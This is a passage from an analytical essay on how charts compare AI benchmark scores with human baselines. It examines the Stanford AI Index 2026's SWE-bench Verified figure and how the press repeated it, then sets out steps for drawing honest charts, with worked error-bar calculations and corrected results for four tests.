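The rise from 71.7% to 76.8% is no better a measure of a year's progress, because OpenAI's announced score and the leaderboard's score come from different set-ups. METR's time horizons show that AI's ability to do software work grew very quickly over this period. The AI Index was right that AI was accelerating, but it chose a poor figure to illustrate this.

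The test was also an odd choice by then. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) appeared in February, two months before the AI Index. OpenAI had created the "Verified" version in 2024 to remove impossible tasks from the original SWE-bench, but stopped using it because of contamination and flawed tests. Contamination may have raised the 76.8% score by helping models solve some of the 384 tasks counted as solved, while flawed tests may have lowered it by rejecting correct repairs among the other 116.

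### What readers took from the figure

Analytics Drift's *The Stanford AI Index 2026 Is Out*, written on the day of release, reports that coding performance rose to near 100% "of the human baseline", so the full report probably included that qualifier from the start. Four other press accounts do not include it.

The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress* reports a jump from 60 to nearly 100 percent on SWE-bench. OODA Loop's *The 2026 AI Index Report* repeats the sentence from Stanford HAI's web summary word for word. VentureBeat listed the SWE-bench figure with results from GAIA and WebArena, two tests of AI agents, where the best systems completed 74.5% and 74.3% of tasks. A reader would naturally take the SWE-bench figure as a share of tasks completed too, and conclude that agents had almost mastered software repair while still failing a quarter of the tasks on the other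 tests. Measured by share of tasks completed, all three scores were within three points of one another.

Bossblog (2026) stated the likely misreading outright, writing that scores rose from "roughly 60 percent correct to near 100 percent". The word "correct" is not in any of Stanford HAI's versions. Bossblog presented the claim as the report's main technical finding and addressed executives planning large investments in AI infrastructure.

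Such readers may act on the number. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that companies use coding scores to decide which tools to buy. If a manager has 100 faults like those in the test, a 98% success rate would leave two for the staff, while a 76.8% rate would leave about 23. METR's review suggests that the project's maintainers would also send back many of the repairs that passed the automatic checks. The manager would need a different number of programmers in each case. Models have improved since February 2026, so these figures describe the systems in the report, not the best ones available now.

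Small errors also persist once others copy them. In the August 2026 copy of the full report, Stanford HAI gives the best clock-reading score as 50.6% in the benchmark chapter but still has 50.1% in the takeaways at the front. The Decoder repeated the 50.1%. That half-point difference is harmless, but the missing baseline on SWE-bench Verified spread in the same way, through writers who worked from the summary.

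Five accounts are too few to show how common the misreading was, and they are evidence about writers more than about readers. Whoever copied the summary for OODA Loop may have understood it. Only Bossblog's wording definitely shows a misunderstanding. To test readers directly, researchers could show people the sentence with or without the words "of the human baseline" and ask how many of 100 faults the best model could repair.

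## How to draw or check such a chart

Eight steps prevent most of the errors described so far. Each step makes the chart slower to read, so a chart maker needs to know how much it helps.

| Step | Error it prevents | Cost in legibility |
|---|---|---|
| Write down the question the chart has to answer | Using test scores to settle a question about jobs or intelligence | A longer, duller title |
| Fix the rule for including tests before looking at the results | Showing mainly the tests that AI has passed | More lines, some of them flat |
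| Name the human group, and draw a band where baselines differ | Mistaking crowdworkers for experts | Several labels and shaded areas in place of one clean line |
| Mark the chance level and the highest possible score | Giving credit for guessing, or mistaking a full score for stalled progress | Two extra marks for each test |
| Add error bars to the AI and human scores | Treating a tiny lead as a win | Clutter where curves lie close together |
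| Label each line with the test's name | Mistaking one test for a whole ability | Names that most readers don't know |
| Date the results | Mistaking old results for current ones | A line of small print |
| Publish the raw numbers | Mistakes that no outsider can find | Almost none, since a link is enough |

All this detail would be unreadable on a chart with eleven curves. The best fix is a small panel for each test, with raw scores from 0 to 100% so that every panel has the same ceiling. A dotted line at 25% can mark chance on a four-option test. The reader loses the single human line that all the curves cross, which is the most striking feature of the usual chart. If that line has to stay, the details can go in a table underneath.

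### Before looking at the results

The right kind of chart depends on the question it is meant to answer. A chart showing when AI first outscored crowdworkers on GLUE needs dates and a line for the human score. A chart showing whether AI is improving faster than it used to needs a scale that links old tests to new ones, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, but it doesn't need a human line. Neither chart can show whether AI could replace a company's analysts.

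A reasonable inclusion rule for the 2026 AI Index would be to plot every test for which the benchmark chapter gives both an AI score and a human one. Stanford HAI plotted eleven tests, and AI was below the human line on three of them: MMMU, OSWorld and SWE-bench Verified. The rule would add at least four more:

| Test | Best AI score | Human score | AI as a share of the human score |
|---|---|---|---|
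| LongBench v2 (very long documents) | 57.7% | 53.7% | 107% |
| Video-MMMU (learning from educational videos) | 66.0% | 74.4% | 89% |
| GAIA (multi-step tasks for an assistant) | 74.5% | 92% | 81% |
| ClockBench (reading clock faces) | 50.6% | 90.7% | 56% |

AI would then be below the line on six tests out of 15, or 40% instead of 27%. Including tests that AI has not passed can also mislead. In Stanford HAI's list for Video-MMMU, the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024. The gap may exist only because nobody had entered the strongest models of 2025. A chart maker should end such a curve at the last serious attempt instead of extending it to the present.

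The rule should include a date so that readers can tell whether it came before the results. STREAM, a reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, similarly requires a developer that names a worrying score to state whether it chose that score before or after running the test.

### Describing the humans

Most of STREAM's items on human baselines can be used for any chart with a line showing human performance. Each item sets a minimum for partial credit and lists the further details needed for full credit.

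| Subject | Minimum | For full credit | Place on a chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| The people | Their number and qualifications | How the testers recruited them | Label on the human line, such as "15 biology PhDs" |
| Their scores | An average or similar figure | A margin of error, and any differences between their test and the AI's | Shaded band, with the differences in the caption |
| Their working conditions | Time allowed, and resources such as internet access | Rewards, and the time they actually spent | Caption |
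| No human baseline | The reason, and another point of comparison | Evidence for both | A labelled reference line that isn't called human |
| Size of the test | Number of questions the AI answered | How the testers chose them, if they used only some | Beside the test's name |
| The AI's score | A margin of error | Number of runs | Error bars |

McCaslin and colleagues base some of this on recommendations for human baselines that Wei and colleagues published in 2025. The recommendations include calculating in advance how many people a study needs, scoring people and AI with the same measure, and giving people enough time and reason to do well.

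Chart makers can easily overlook differences between the two tests. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, redrew a Google chart that compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. The new chart adds expert scores from published studies and shows the model ahead of experts on three of the six tests and perhaps level with them on the others.

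However, on one of the six, a virology test, the experts had to find every correct answer in a list, while Gemini only had to choose one, as Reed and colleagues disclose in their caption. This probably makes a large difference. OpenAI's o1 scored 59% when it had to choose one answer and 35% when it had to find them all, though the questions also differed slightly. Experts would presumably score higher on the easier version too, so the redrawn chart makes Gemini look better relative to them than it should.

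All three companies whose reports Reed and colleagues examined had used some version of this test, but none gave both the human score and the margins of error needed for a comparison. Google gave only the margins of error, and OpenAI and Anthropic gave only the human scores.

Under STREAM, a developer gets no credit for a human baseline that appears only in the benchmark's original paper. This rule is sensible for charts too, because people copy them without the surrounding report. A report can get full marks under STREAM even if the test itself is poor, because the marks reflect only how thorough the reporting is.

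When two studies of similar people disagree, a band between their scores represents the results more accurately than a single line. For GPQA, the band would run from the 70% in *FrontierScience* (2026) to Stanford HAI's 81.2%. A band should not combine different kinds of people, for whom two labelled lines are much clearer. On MMLU, a band would stretch from the crowdworkers' score to the estimated expert score, and almost any model would fall inside it.

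### Error bars

An error bar shows how much a score might have changed if the test had contained different questions of the same kind. If p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way. For the best AI score of 2025 on GPQA Diamond, 93% on 198 questions, the calculation is

1.96 × √(0.93 × 0.07 / 198) = 0.036

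The interval is therefore 93% plus or minus 3.6 points, or 89.4% to 96.6%. This simple method is slightly off near 100%, because a score there has more room to fall than to rise. The Wilson interval, a standard correction, gives 88.6% to 95.8%.

The same method gives the human score of 81.2% an interval of 75.2% to 86.0%, which is entirely below the AI's. But this interval accounts only for luck in the choice of questions. If a study tested five experts, another five might have scored quite differently, and a chart maker needs each person's score to account for that.

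Two error bars can overlap even when the difference between the scores is probably real. In a made-up example for STREAM, a model scores 47.3%, with an interval of 42.1% to 52.5%, and 15 experts average 62%, with an interval of 51.7% to 72.3%. The bars overlap slightly. To find the margin of error for the difference, combine the two margins:

√(5.2² + 10.3²) = 11.5

The experts' lead is 14.7 points, plus or minus 11.5, so they are probably ahead. If people and AI answered the same questions, comparing their results question by question usually gives a smaller margin of error.

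Running a model several times reduces the effect of luck on its answers but doesn't add any questions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) allows for this in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). For most results, AISI ran each task ten times, calculated a success rate for each task, and based the error bar on how much those rates varied between tasks.

Related questions also widen the margin of error. ClockBench has four questions about each of 180 clocks, and a model that misreads a clock may get all four wrong. For a score of 50%, the margin is 3.7 points if the 720 answers are independent, but 7.3 points if each clock counts as a single answer. The true margin is somewhere between the two. AISI has published a statistical method, HiBayES, for tests with this structure.

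Error bars also leave out the effects of how the test is set up. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the sampling error at a score of 90% is only half a point. Yet Stanford HAI reports that rewording the instructions could change MMLU scores by 4–5%.

The best score on a test is likely to be inflated by luck. Suppose ten models would each get 90% of GPQA-style questions right in the long run, and their errors are unrelated. On a 198-question test, the highest of their ten scores would average about 93%. Real models tend to miss the same questions, which makes the effect smaller. A chart maker can check for this inflation by retesting the top model on new questions.

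### Labels, dates and raw numbers

A test's name may not be enough to identify a score. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-5 scoring 99.4% "on MATH". The full description has five levels: the MATH family of tests, a collection by the company Artificial Analysis, the test MATH-500, its advanced section, and accuracy as the measure. "MATH-500, advanced section" would fit beside a curve, and the rest could go in the data file.

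That file should give the source and set-up of every point, because results from different sources often disagree. Reuel and colleagues examined about 100,000 published results. For 98.2% of model-test pairs, only one organisation had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, 52% of the time their scores differed by more than 5%, which is larger than many of AI's leads over people.

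Each point also needs the model's release date and the test date. AISI plots models by their original release date even when it tested a later version, and warns that this may make progress look slower than it was. AISI keeps its high-risk questions secret to prevent misuse, which is a good reason to withhold the questions but does not justify withholding scores.

### Four curves redrawn

Here are the last points on four of the AI Index's curves, first as a percentage of human performance and then with the corrections. The human range for OSWorld is a margin of error, and the other two ranges come from different baselines.

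| Test | As published | AI score, with 95% interval | Human score | Corrected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 114.5% | 93.0% (88.6–95.8%) | 70–81.2%, experts | AI ahead, at 115–133% |
| OSWorld | 92% | 66.3% (61.3–70.9%) | 72.4% (67.6–76.7%), computer science students | AI probably behind |
| MMMU | 99.6% | 88.2% | 82.6–88.6%, experts | Too close to call, at 99.6–107% |
| SWE-bench Verified | "Close to 100%" | 76.8% (72.9–80.3%) | None given | No comparison possible |

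AI's lead on GPQA Diamond survives every correction, whichever expert score is right.

On OSWorld, allowing for the margin of error, AI scored somewhere between 13 points below people and about level with them. Its rise on the test, from roughly 12% to 66.3%, is far too large to be luck. Agents have since passed the human baseline, so the shortfall is out of date.

MMMU would need about 49,000 questions for the best model's shortfall of 0.4 points to exceed the margin of error, assuming that people's errors and the model's were unrelated, and it has far fewer. We can safely conclude only that AI had reached the range of expert scores.

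SWE-bench Verified would have no human line, because the AI Index never states the human baseline it used. The claim that AI had nearly matched human programmers would have to be removed, as would the jump from 60%.

### Other ways to compare AI with people

AISI draws its own version of the chart from tests it wrote and human scores it measured. The tests include more than 280 open-ended questions each in biology and chemistry. People with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set. AISI uses the percent-of-human scale with the human line at 0 instead of 100%, so +0.6 means a score 60% higher than the experts'.

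In biology, the best models rose from −0.4 in 2022 to +0.6 in 2025, the latter equivalent to a score of about 61%. AISI's charts avoid several common faults. The questions are private, so they are unlikely to be in any model's training data, and the caption gives the human scores and the experts' qualifications.

AISI doesn't give the number of experts, and the error bars cover only the models. This matters because an error in the human score has a larger effect when that score is low. If the experts' true average were 43% instead of 38%, the best model's score on the chart would drop from +0.6 to +0.4. Outsiders can't repeat the test because AISI publishes neither the questions nor the models' names.

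The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s summary describes AI as "up to 90% better" than experts at troubleshooting experiments. The experts scored 44%, so the best systems scored about 83%. That is a large lead, but only on written questions. AISI cautions that knowledge alone is far from enough to match the help a PhD researcher gives in a laboratory.

AISI regards studies that compare people working with and without AI as the gold standard for measuring how much AI helps them, though such studies are slow and expensive. In one, non-experts wrote laboratory protocols. The odds of producing a workable protocol were 4.7 times as high for those with AI as for those with only the internet, with an interval of 2.8 to 7.9. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, that ratio would mean 54% of the AI group did. Such a study shows how useful AI is to novices, but not whether it could replace an expert.

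A different advantage of head-to-head contests is that the people are trying to win. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, Google's AI systems scored 28 points in 2024 and 35 in 2025. A chart of those scores would show a modest rise, because the contest has only six problems and the AI solved one more. It would miss the bigger change, which is that the 2025 AI worked in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit, whereas in 2024 experts had to translate the problems into a formal language and the computing took days. The contestants are also school students, so a gold medal doesn't show how AI compares with professional mathematicians.

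The Arena ranking compares models only with each other, not with people. In March 2026, Anthropic's best model was 22 points ahead of OpenAI's, so under the standard Elo formula it would be expected to win about 53% of votes between the two. Voters may prefer a longer or better-styled answer to a more accurate one. Adding answers written by people would allow a comparison with humans, but only of how much voters liked the answers.

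A third approach is to plot the length of the tasks AI can do, measured in human working time, as METR does with its time horizon. Such a chart has no human line to cross, and its scale doesn't run out until AI can do the longest tasks in the set. Task length also helps in interpreting some of the earlier results. The students who set OSWorld's human baseline took about two minutes per task, so an agent can beat their score without being able to do a day's work.

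The weak point of such a chart is its measure of how long tasks take humans. For its cyber-security tasks, AISI used experts' estimates, not timed attempts. It found in 2025 that the length of task AI completes with 50% success was doubling roughly every eight months. If all the estimates were twice the true times, AI would reach each task length eight months later than the chart shows, but the doubling time would be the same. If the experts overestimated only the long tasks, the chart would overstate the growth rate. For example, if estimated task length rises sixfold in two years, it doubles about every nine months, but if the true rise is threefold, it doubles only about every 15 months.

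A success rate of 50% is also too low for most work, and the result depends on which tasks the testers choose. By May 2026, AISI reported that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling every few months and that the pace had increased, but it described its set of cyber tasks as "narrow".

### Questions for a reader who has only the picture

- **Which tests are these?** If the labels name only abilities, such as "reasoning", find the tests before repeating the claim.
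- **Who were the humans?** "Human performance" could mean one practised annotator, five crowdworkers voting or an expert nobody tested.
- **What does 100% mean?** It may be the human score or a perfect score.
- **How high could each line go?** A curve that levels off just above the human line may have run out of questions to get right.
- **Could the lead be luck?** When both scores are around 85%, a lead of less than about seven points may be chance on a test of 200 questions. On 1,000 questions, the figure is about three points.
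- **When do the results end?** The date of publication, or of a web page visit, may be years later.
- **Which tests are missing?** If AI has passed everything on the chart, look for the rule that decided what went on it.
- **Does the caption go beyond test scores?** Any claim about jobs, understanding or intelligence needs other evidence.
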